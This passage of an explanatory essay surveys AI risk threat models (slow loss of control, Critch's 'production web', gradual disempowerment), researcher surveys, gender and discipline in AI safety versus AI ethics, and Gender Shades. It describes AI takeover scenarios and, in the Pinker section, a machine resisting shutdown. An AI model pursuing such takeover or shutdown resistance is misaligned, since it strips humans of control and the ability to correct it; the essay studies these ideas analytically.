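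Christiano had not entirely given up the older scenario. He wrote that if takeoff were fast enough, companies would have no time to put AI to wide use, and his expectations would look more like the stereotype. The same basic problems would then arise inside a single laboratory. His disagreement with Yudkowsky was largely about how quickly AI would improve and how widely it would spread first.

Some readers thought Christiano had made the danger sound too mild. One argued that armies would be robotic by then, so AIs could take control by force, and complained that a Vox article had missed this. Another still found the stereotype of a sudden AI takeover plausible if a lot of spare hardware was waiting for one last discovery. Christiano replied that he wanted to describe failure under something like business as usual, because people who doubted a fast takeoff might otherwise conclude that there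 was no risk.

In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he explained why the loss of control would be permanent. Once people have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves, they cannot undo the change, because by then almost everyone doing anything in the world is an AI that doesn't want it undone. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said the most likely dangers involved a world where very few humans understand the most important domains.

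### The production web

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020) argued that technical researchers should prepare for many AIs rather than one. Krueger was a machine learning researcher in Montreal. Critch, a mathematician who had traded stocks at Jane Street, was very much an insider in the AI risk community. He had worked at Yudkowsky's institute and co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which has close ties to Less Wrong.

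Most safety research at the time dealt with one person giving instructions to one AI. Critch and Krueger thought this arrangement would not last. As soon as someone could delegate work to a powerful AI, other people would want a share of the control, its makers would sell copies and rivals would build their own. Many people would then delegate to many AIs, and an AI that served its owner well could still interact badly with the rest. Their example was the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms helped cause a sudden plunge in the American stock market.

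Critch and Krueger also gave reasons for optimism. Governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem, and institutions might manage AI equally well. Critch and Krueger did not try to predict whether institutions would succeed, but they thought it wise to prepare for failure in advance.

Some alignment researchers who turned to systemic risks avoided the idea of superintelligence because they thought it added unnecessary assumptions. A virus can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than it. Similarly, an economy of automated companies might become impossible to stop even if no single company in it were especially clever. Machines can work on Mars, but people need oxygen, clean water and a narrow range of temperatures, so an economy that changed the Earth without regard for those needs would probably make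 it uninhabitable for humans.

Critch turned this into a story the next year in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The story begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. The software soon does most of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, since they can make deals faster than firms run by humans. They eventually form a "production web" that needs no outside suppliers.

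The web sells people excellent goods at very low prices, so prosecutors struggle to show that it has harmed anyone. By the time people are sure that its aims conflict with their survival, they depend on it for basic needs and cannot shut it down. It then gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch told the story several times with different details. In one version companies automate management first, and in another they start with engineering. Banks may fall behind or automate too. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whoever automates next. He compared this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others carry on and she catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. So fixing one company's AI would not be enough. People would also have to reduce the pressure to compete.

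The story does not depend on a slow takeoff. In its fastest version, automated organisations cover the planet with factories about two years after their first deals. Critch noted that grey goo, the self-copying nanomachines that had worried the Extropians, is an even faster variant.

Christiano raised what seems to be the most important objection. A firm whose AI serves its shareholders can also automate fully, trade with other firms and produce as efficiently as they do. Its profits still belong to people, who can spend them on food and clean air, so he asked at what point its resources would be used against them. Critch's story works only if competition puts firms that look after people at a disadvantage. That would happen if looking after people made a firm noticeably less efficient, or if nobody paid for the damage to air and water. Otherwise, giving each firm an AI that serves its owners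 might solve most of the problem.

Critch knew he had crossed a boundary between disciplines. He worried that researchers in the humanities and social sciences were making most of the discoveries about such risks, including the structural risks that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described. Few people who thought technically about extinction also thought that way about processes without a single agent behind them. He thanked Thomas Krendl Gilbert for interdisciplinary advice and linked his idea to the sociological concept of a "field", in which people's behaviour depends on the structure around them.

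### Erosion without a takeover

Neither of the next two scenarios requires a power-seeking AI. Kasirzadeh, the philosopher who proposed the accumulative hypothesis, had earlier trained in systems engineering and mathematics. She analysed the danger with the methods engineers use for power grids and financial networks. These methods trace how a disturbance starts, spreads along connections, grows through feedback and pushes the whole system past a tipping point.

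Her example is set in 2040. AI-written propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals have broken into household devices and linked them into networks that attack power grids. Governments respond to unrest with more surveillance, which causes more unrest. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society could probably survive any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to deal with, and an outside shock that would once have been manageable could now be fatal.

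It is hard to show that the collapse would be permanent. Societies have recovered from terrible plagues and wars, and Kasirzadeh leaves open how to find the threshold beyond which recovery becomes impossible. But she offers a plausible reason why earlier writers paid less attention to this route. They mostly thought about AI using models in which a single agent acts on its environment to earn rewards, which led them to focus on the agent's goals and see the environment only as something it acts on.

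*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, described a different slow process. Kulveit was a physicist who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and had his own group at Charles University in Prague. His co-authors were Krueger; David Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto; Nora Ammann, who worked for a British research agency; Deger Turan, who ran a forecasting site; and Raymond Douglas, a generalist at a small research group. The six were more spread out geographically than the founders had been, though five of them were men.

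"Gradual Disempowerment" starts by arguing that economies and governments serve people as well as they do mainly because they need people, though votes and boycotts also help. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A café sells coffee because customers have money, which they mostly earn by doing work that somebody else needs. Governments likewise need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and so have to keep them reasonably content.

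If AI does people's jobs better and more cheaply, companies and governments depend less on people. Workers earn less, so they have less influence over what companies produce. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. The paper compares such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which often give their citizens little say. An automated police force would not refuse to fire on a crowd. All this can happen without any AI plotting against people, because companies and officials hand over each job when a machine does it better.

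The usual remedies can move the problem from the economy to politics. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income, people can buy things again, but they then depend on a government that no longer needs them. They might live comfortably but have little influence or, in a worse outcome, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford to live.

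The comparison with oil states is useful but not decisive. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, partly because it was one before it found oil and partly because it still taxes its citizens heavily. This suggests strong institutions could survive the change if people protected them early. Good AI advisers might also warn citizens that they were losing power and help them organise. Kulveit and his co-authors doubt this would be enough, because a company or country that kept humans in charge would still be at a disadvantage against its competitors. This is the dispute between Christiano and Critch applied to whole societies.

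These researchers' training seems to have affected how they explained slow failure more than whether they feared it. Christiano's mechanism is optimisation by trial and error, which is how machine learning works. Critch, the former trader, wrote about deals between companies, and Kasirzadeh used the tools of systems engineering. Kulveit and his co-authors had to go outside their own fields, to history and political science, to explain why governments serve their citizens. They called for help from economics, sociology and anthropology, among other subjects.

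Outside events probably help explain the timing of this turn. By 2019 many companies were selling machine learning products, so a future with many AIs was easier to imagine than it had been in 2000. Political scientists had also begun to write about AI, and Critch had read them. A few newcomers from other disciplines may therefore have influenced the field without changing its overall make-up.

### What researchers believed by 2020

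In August 2020 Sam Clarke and two colleagues sent a questionnaire to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied (56%). The results appeared in 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely it was that the cause was each of five scenarios, or something else.

The five scenarios were Bostrom's single AI that quickly takes over the world, the two halves of Christiano's essay, a war that AI made worse, and deliberate misuse. The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each, and 20% for "other scenarios" (medians need not add up to 100%). The typical respondent therefore considered the lone superintelligence no more likely than the other four, though it had received far more attention.

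But the respondents disagreed widely. Every scenario received an estimate of 70% or more from at least one respondent, and the middle half of the estimates for the lone superintelligence ranged from 5% to 20%. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Misaligned AI also remained the main fear, with a median combined probability of 50% for the lone superintelligence and Christiano's two scenarios.

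Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the lone superintelligence. This is the most useful result for the question of make-up, because the respondents' gender and early training had stayed the same and a change in membership cannot have produced the shift. However, the figure relies on memory. People who had entered the field after reading Bostrom's book may also have started with very high estimates, which had more room to fall than to rise. And some respondents may have lowered their estimates because they came to think another disaster would happen first, without doubting the arguments for a fast takeoff.

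Clarke and his colleagues did not publish a breakdown of the answers by gender or discipline. The sample also included policy researchers from several institutes, so it does not represent technical alignment researchers alone.

### Gender, discipline and engagement

The 2024 figures on gender and age come from AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, posted two questionnaires on Less Wrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible reply. About 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists working in other areas took part. One reader who gave up on the long questionnaire suspected it had attracted junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment researchers had funding for their work and about 75% had been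 doing it for over a year.

Women in the alignment sample were slightly less likely to see alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. They were also more likely to want a multidisciplinary field, and slightly less likely to think that an alignment researcher needs a background in computing, mathematics, physics or engineering. These differences fit the idea that a more gender-balanced field would consider risks beyond those from a single dangerous AI system.

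The evidence is thin, though, because a ratio of nine to one implies only about a dozen women. In a comparison of 12 women with 113 men, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 0.6 standard deviations between the averages. Suppose the true gap is 0.5. Raising the share of women from 10% to 50% would then move the field's average by

0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 standard deviations,

which is a small composition effect for a huge change in membership. Opinions about control or coexistence are also not threat models. A person could favour coexistence and still think that a lone superintelligence was the main danger.

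The next generation may be less male. MATS is a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Ryan Kidd, who helps run it, posted the fellowship's figures in reply to AE Studio.

| Group | Men per woman | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AE Studio's alignment researchers, 2024 | 9 | 10% |
| MATS mentors, winter 2023–24 | 12 | 8% |
| MATS fellows, winter 2023–24 | 4 | 20% |
| MATS applicants, winter 2023–24 | 4.6 | 18% |
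| MATS applicants, summer 2024 | 2.6 | 28% |
| AE Studio's effective altruists, 2024 | 2 | 33% |

Kidd also compared research interests by gender among the 719 applicants to the next two rounds (summer 2024 and winter 2024–25) who had given their gender. Interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model computes its answers, leaned most strongly towards men. Interest in AI governance and in cooperative AI, which studies how AIs and people can work together, leaned most strongly towards women. These two fields have more to do with institutions and with many interacting systems.

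He attributed this to the applicants' different disciplines. Men make up about 80% of software engineers and physicists, while women make up about 60% of people in the humanities. If he is right, a woman with a physics degree may have similar interests to her male classmates, and recruiting more political scientists would change the field more than recruiting more female programmers. The published comparison does not separate gender from discipline, so it cannot show whether he is right.

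Engagement with a movement seems to matter more than demographics. In surveys of effective altruists between 2022 and 2024, it predicted people's priorities far better. This matches the older Less Wrong surveys, in which committed readers were more worried about AI whatever their age or gender. AE Studio found no significant difference in concern about AI between newer and longer-standing effective altruists, but years in a movement are a poor measure of engagement, since someone can belong for a decade and rarely take part. As on Less Wrong, taking part may have changed people's priorities, or people who already had those priorities may have been more likely to take part.

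### The leaders' survey of 2026

By 2026 leaders in AI safety were looking for other problems to work on alongside misaligned AI. In February the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees to rate whether each area should get more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The 59 people who allowed their answers to be published included many leaders of AI safety organisations. Their average rating was −0.14 for misaligned takeover and +0.78 for AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize power, perhaps to set up a permanent dictatorship.

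Respondents who expected AI to be capable of nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk of misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. When asked which kinds of work most needed extra money, respondents favoured advocacy, policy and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14.

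The leaders may still have considered misaligned AI the greatest danger while believing that additional money would do more good elsewhere. AI-enabled takeover also differs from a systemic failure because it has an obvious culprit. As in the lone superintelligence scenario, one actor gains control before anyone can stop it, but that actor is human. The leaders had become more interested in politics, but not necessarily in a slow decline that no one directs.

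Kulveit objected to how the organisers presented the results. He said they had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, then given them memos by prominent members of the same circle that promoted work on human takeover. The organisers then, he said, reported the guests' agreement as the opinion of the field's leaders. He guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He also thought the question was ambiguous, because some people might have voted to expand everything while others assumed a fixed budget.

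One of the organisers replied that attendees had decided by vote which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. Another commenter named several groups with distinct views, including Yudkowsky's institute, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee judged that about half of the listed groups were decently represented. The survey is good evidence of what one influential circle wanted to fund, but weaker evidence about alignment researchers as a whole.

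### How money, fellowships and forums pass on priorities

Members of that circle influence what newcomers read and who pays them. Ahmed and colleagues trace a student's path from a campus group to a technology company and describe a culture that reinforces itself.

Funding can make a priority look more popular than it is. The effective altruists in AE Studio's survey rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, but they wrongly expected the rest of the movement to put AI first. Funding was closer to that expectation than to their own views, so they may have inferred their colleagues' opinions from what the largest foundation funded. The sample left out people doing technical alignment work, who would have rated AI higher. This omission means the survey understates the movement's support for AI safety, but it doesn't explain why respondents misjudged one another so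 badly.

Fellowships have a more direct effect, since fellows usually work on something their mentor knows how to supervise. According to the publication Transformer, applications to the MATS fellowship rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. A few donors with ties to effective altruism pay for much of this training. If those donors and mentors favour one approach, hundreds of young people have a reason to learn it.

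Funding may have helped make mechanistic interpretability popular. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it misguided and blamed the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. The academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe observed that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "there is free pizza." Many researchers also think the work is valuable in itself, so its popularity does not prove that money created it.

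Personal ties also connect these institutions. Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where the evaluator METR began as a project. He later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Such ties mean that a few people who know one another well can affect research, funding and policy at once, though they are common in small fields and do not show that anyone acted improperly.

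There is a good case for this closeness. Until recently most academics regarded the subject as "very fringe", in Krueger's words, and a community of believers kept it going for years. Formal publication is also slow for a field that moves as fast as AI, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Peer review in computer science also has serious problems, and some overworked reviewers now pass the job to ChatGPT.

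The forums also let researchers discuss systemic scenarios early on. Christiano and Critch published theirs as blog posts without data, and informed readers soon argued with them in detail. So a closed community can change its mind, at least when people it already trusts challenge it.

It is less clear how well alignment researchers listen to outsiders. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided academic publication, some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Specialists in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. One group of researchers has compared studies of "scheming" by AI with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which enthusiastic scientists read too much into what their animals did. The group takes the danger seriously, but warns that a close-knit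 community that already expects rogue AI may be too quick to see signs of it.

Insularity may mostly have delayed the field's attention to systemic risks. Christiano wrote that none of his concerns were new, and more than forty years earlier Weizenbaum had described organisations relying on programs that nobody understood. People who study bureaucracies could have told the field a good deal about how targets go wrong. In AE Studio's survey, more than 55% of alignment researchers agreed that their field should be more multidisciplinary. When Kidd asked whether respondents had suggested how to achieve this, AE Studio replied that they had named subjects such as psychology, law and sociology but had made few practical proposals.

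## AI ethics researchers and the argument about gender and race

While alignment researchers studied how people might lose control of AI in the future, AI ethics researchers studied the harm that companies and public agencies were already doing with it. They write about biased software, surveillance and the low-paid workers who label data for AI companies. They mostly fear institutional failure. For example, a bank might buy a program that turns down loan applicants from poor districts, and never check it for bias. Many of the field's leading figures are women of colour, including the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and Rediet Abebe and the sociologist Ruha Benjamin. Some in the field have argued that fear of superintelligence reflects the gender, race and wealth of those who hold it.

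### Who works on AI ethics

In 2016 Gebru counted six Black people, including herself, among the 5,500 attendees at NeurIPS, the largest academic AI conference. Black in AI says this led her and Abebe to start the organisation. The MacArthur Foundation, one of its funders, says the group has over 6,000 members in more than 100 countries.

The main meeting for AI ethics research is the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which began in 2018. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) reports a survey emailed to 918 of the conference's authors, reviewers and organisers, of whom 60 replied. About 42% of those who answered the question said they belonged to a marginalised or disadvantaged group. Three quarters had expertise in science or engineering, and 39% in the humanities, social sciences or arts (some had both). Of the 54 who described their politics, 67% were liberal and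 none were conservative or libertarian. The response rate was 6.5%, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Libertarians were common among Less Wrong's early respondents, so the two communities seem to differ in politics as well as in gender and race. They differ less in training, since most FAccT respondents also had a technical background.

Better figures on gender come from research on language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, looked up 750 leading authors. Women were 34% of the 150 who worked on bias, fairness or ethics, but 18% of the 600 who worked on other topics, such as machine translation. The gap is too large to be chance. Tint attributes some of it to self-selection, since people who have suffered from a field's lack of diversity are more likely to study fairness. Students may also follow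 role models who resemble them, and fairness research may be more welcoming. Still, about two thirds of the leading fairness authors were men.

AI ethics is narrow in other ways. Tint found that only 10% of the leading fairness authors worked in Asia, compared with 27% of the others. *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023) found that 84% of 128 papers from the conference relied entirely on Western participants. The field's topics also reflect its technical training. Of the 224 papers from the first four conferences, 69% dealt with fairness and 26% with accountability. Most of the accountability work proposed auditing tools or industry standards. Very little of it concerned regulation or how to enforce it, so having more women and people of colour evidently didn't lead the field to focus on those subjects.

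### *Gender Shades*

As a student, Buolamwini found that face detection software did not work on her dark-skinned face, and she had to use her white roommate's face to finish an assignment. Later, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, she wore a white mask so that another program would detect her. She described both episodes in *When the robot doesn't see dark skin*, a 2018 New York Times article.

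In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female. The usual test photographs would have hidden errors on darker faces, because about 80% of the people in one major collection and 86% in another had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where women held a large share of the seats. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type using a six-point medical scale, and the study counted the three lightest types as lighter and the others as darker.

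| Group | Share of portraits | Microsoft errors | Face++ errors | IBM errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

IBM's overall error rate is the average of the four groups, weighted by their size:

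0.213 × 34.7 + 0.250 × 12.0 + 0.233 × 7.1 + 0.303 × 0.3 ≈ 12.1%.

Darker-skinned women account for 7.4 percentage points of the 12.1% overall error rate, although they are about a fifth of the sample. The product fails on them a third of the time, but a company could truthfully advertise 88% accuracy and never notice.

The European portraits tended to be sharper, which might have explained the result. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included many people of both skin types. The pattern was much the same. On these portraits, Microsoft's program made mistakes only with darker-skinned women, misclassifying 23.8% of them.

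In the study's threat model, the danger comes from institutions. A company might train a program on unrepresentative photographs and publish a single accuracy figure, or none. A police force might then buy similar software, with no rule requiring anyone to test it on the people it will be used on. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter in a security video. That software identified people rather than guessing their gender, but this was the kind of failure Buolamwini and Gebru had warned about.

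Buolamwini's experience led her to this problem, but others could find it too. Researchers had reported in 2012 that facial recognition was less accurate for women, Black people and the young, and a US government test in 2015 found that gender classifiers did worse on women. But the testers used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of their ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. These earlier studies found parts of the answer but did not make the comparison that mattered most. This supports Okruhlik's claim that people with different starting points develop different theories, and in this case anyone could check the theory by counting errors.

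### Crawford's argument from exposure

Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studied the social effects of AI, made the best-known argument about demographics in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a 2016 New York Times article. She wrote that affluent white men were the loudest voices on superintelligence, and that perhaps for them "the biggest threat is the rise of an artificially intelligent apex ...". She argued that people who already faced discrimination had more immediate threats to worry about.

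Her argument depends on three premises: people notice dangers to themselves more readily than dangers to others, affluent white men suffer little from biased software, and these men have enough influence to decide which dangers get attention. If all three are true, a debate led by such men will neglect present harms, whether or not the feared future harms are real.

*Gender Shades*, published two years later, supports the first premise. Some safety researchers accept much of the second. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which Krueger co-wrote, describes AI researchers as wealthier than most people and more likely to benefit from new technology than to be harmed by it. Krueger also fears human extinction from AI, so a person can accept this criticism of the field and still have that fear.

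The argument explains the neglect of bias better than it explains the fear of superintelligence. Most affluent white men have never worried about an AI apex predator, and the Extropians, who were largely such men, mostly dismissed the danger. A comfortable life may leave people free to think about remote dangers, but that does not explain which ones they choose. Extinction would kill the poor too, so they have as much reason as anyone to prevent it.

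Crawford also called the fear of superintelligence a distraction. This is a separate claim about resources, and it could be true even if the fear were reasonable. It is strongest where a foundation or a parliament has a fixed budget, and weaker when applied to people's worries, because worrying about one AI danger may lead them to worry about others.

### Pinker and the alpha male

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) that people who expect clever machines to seize power "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defined intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, whatever the goal is. He argued that the human urge to dominate comes instead from natural selection, which gave one species of primate brain circuits that respond to testosterone, and that engineers have no reason to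 copy them. He found it telling that many of these people never imagined AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems without wanting to rule.

Pinker's first premise, that intelligence is separate from goals, is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. But they disagree about whether an AI would have to lust for power to seek it. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that it would not, since even a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has a reason to resist being switched off. When Pinker repeated the alpha-male remark in a later debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that he had overlooked this point.

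Pinker addressed a version of it in 2015, arguing that an AI could pursue one goal at the expense of human safety only if it arrived faster than engineers could design precautions. He expected plenty of time for trial and error, because progress was "hype-defyingly slow" and nobody would have a lasting economic motive to reproduce the human mind. That part of his case now looks weak, because progress has been fast and several of the world's richest companies say they are trying to build AI that surpasses people.

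The remark about men is therefore an explanation of an error, and it is relevant only once someone has shown that the error exists. Pinker also offered no evidence about who held the view. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, a woman then working for the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, wrote one of the most detailed accounts of how ordinary training could produce an AI that seeks power. One example can't settle whether men are more drawn to the idea, but it shows that the idea doesn't depend on a male imagination.

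### Gebru and Torres on a bundle of ideologies

Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, and a year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She made the next argument with Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who had helped write the history that divides existential risk research into three waves. Torres had been a longtermist before deciding that longtermism was dangerous.

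Gebru and Torres coined the name TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argued that these ideas go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement and motivate much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. They claimed that racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread among those building such AI. In their view, these developers therefore make systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

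The historical premise has some evidence behind it. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. The second premise has some too. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians list in the 1990s. But neither fact shows how common such attitudes are today, and even widespread prejudice would not explain why someone expected a fast takeoff.

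Brennan accepts in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that the label describes assumptions many people in Silicon Valley share, much as American Republicans and Democrats both take elections for granted. But Brennan objects to treating everyone who holds one of the ideas as holding them all, since many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who expects AI to threaten human survival within thirty years will worry about AI first, while someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, and neither needs an unusual philosophy to reach that view.

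Brennan's example creates a further problem. Gebru and Torres put both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen in the bundle. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will cost lives. If the same ideology produces both views, it can explain why both men consider AI enormously important, but not why only Yudkowsky fears it.

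### Safety on whose terms?

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published an editorial in *Science* called *AI safety on whose terms?* They observed that companies were putting money into AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current products. Governments were following them, and Britain had just given £100 million to a new taskforce. Lazar and Nelson argued that the usual technical research could not answer the most important questions, because the danger from an AI system also depends on the people and organisations around it. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach that would study both together.

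This argument is about discipline and power, and it does not depend on the gender or race of safety researchers. The same year, an article from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, came closer to a demographic claim when it said that alignment researchers lacked both ideological and demographic diversity. It also said that democratic institutions should decide which risks matter.

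The choice of terms can affect which harms a policy covers. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compared the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. The blueprint treated discrimination in ordinary use as a safety problem, while the bill was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could therefore be safe under either document and unsafe under the other. Wang also recalled that around the time of Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, Kamala Harris, then vice president, asked "is that not existential for her?" about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit faked photographs.

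She uses "existential" in a different sense from Bostrom, but her point about who gets to set an agenda is fair. A technical researcher could reply that public debate will not reveal whether a model is hiding its aims, and that someone still has to work out how to look inside it. Lazar and Nelson's position leaves room for that work, since they wanted to widen the research. It also fits some of what alignment researchers were already doing. For example, Critch's production web is a sociotechnical threat model, although he arrived at it through mathematics and trading.

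### Do men fear AI more?

Older research on risk shows that white men feared technology less than other people did, not more. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported on a survey of about 1,500 Americans who had rated 25 hazards, including nuclear waste and pesticides. White men rated the risks lower than white women, non-white women and non-white men did. Researchers call this the white male effect.

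Most of the effect came from about 30% of the white men, who rated the hazards as extremely low. These men tended to be richer, better educated, more conservative and more trusting of experts and institutions than other people. In 2007 Dan Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,800 Americans and traced the effect to white men who believed in hierarchy and individual freedom, and who played down risks from activities their own group valued. These findings would lead one to expect a community of prosperous, technically minded white men to be relaxed about AI, as most of the Extropians were.

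Public opinion on AI follows the same pattern. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 and found that 47% of men and 35% of women supported developing AI. In later American surveys, women have been more likely than men to expect harm from AI and to favour regulating it or pausing its development.

*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 survey in which 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 AI dangers, including job losses, discrimination and superintelligence. Misinformation worried them most, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Women were slightly more concerned overall, even after allowing for age, education, politics and other traits, but all these traits together explained only 8% of the variation between people.

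These results count against the idea that men fear AI more, but they don't show whether gender affects which AI danger people choose to work on. Suppose women rate their worry about misinformation at 3.2 out of 4 and about superintelligence at 2.6, while men rate theirs at 2.6 and 2.4. Women would be more worried about both, but men would worry about superintelligence nearly as much as misinformation, so a man who could work on only one problem would be more likely than a woman to pick superintelligence.

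Travis M. gives some reason to doubt that such differences are large among the public. For most of the 16 dangers, no demographic trait had a correlation with concern stronger than 0.15. People who were more worried about one danger were also more worried about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of superintelligence reduces concern about other dangers. Politics made a difference in two cases, with conservatives somewhat less concerned about inequality and discrimination, the subjects most central to AI ethics. The liberal politics of FAccT's members may therefore partly explain what they study, alongside their gender and race.

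A survey of the public is also weak evidence about the few people who devote their careers to a danger. A group of 1,000 programmers, for example, might have 800 men and 200 women. If 1% of the men and 2% of the women fear superintelligence enough to join an organization about it, eight men and four women will join. The organization will be two-thirds male even though the women were twice as likely to join. A mostly male AI risk community could therefore reflect the fields it recruited from, even if men were no more prone to the fear than women.

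Within the research fields, Tint's figures and the slight differences among alignment researchers suggest that gender has a modest effect on which subjects researchers choose, but in both cases people chose their own field.

### How separate the two fields are

Safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for terms typical of each field. They then used a language model to discard irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. About 45% contained only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms and 9.5% both.

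They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. They also counted how many co-author links separated safety researchers from ethics researchers. Five or fewer links connected 16.9% of these pairs, compared with 21.5% when they kept the same network but assigned the labels at random. The separation is real, but it looks much smaller by the second measure than by the first.

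Only half of the researchers who published regularly belonged purely to one side. The other half used terms from both fields in their papers, though some may have used a word such as "fairness" only in passing.

A few prolific people connect AI safety and AI ethics. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths from one field to the other, which Roytburg and Miller took as a sign that contact between the fields is fragile. However, the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the field labels, so the same few people would have connected almost any two groups of these authors. When they instead rewired the collaborations at random, keeping each author's number of links, the figure fell to 77.0%. The network therefore depends on its best-connected authors clearly more than chance would predict, but this is mostly a feature of the whole network and not of the divide between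 safety and ethics.

The study does not name these authors or give their gender, race or training, so it cannot show whether women or social scientists more often bridge the two fields. It also measures only co-authorship, and safety and ethics researchers may read one another's work but publish separately because their studies need different collaborators. Safety researchers often test models for dangerous behaviour, while ethics researchers audit products for unequal treatment.

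## AI experts across countries and disciplines

Safety and ethics researchers rarely work together, so surveying only one of the two fields gives little evidence of what AI experts in general fear. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland put members of both fields on one panel, along with security specialists, lawyers, bank staff and policy advisers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* how these 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 dangers.

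### One panel and 24 dangers

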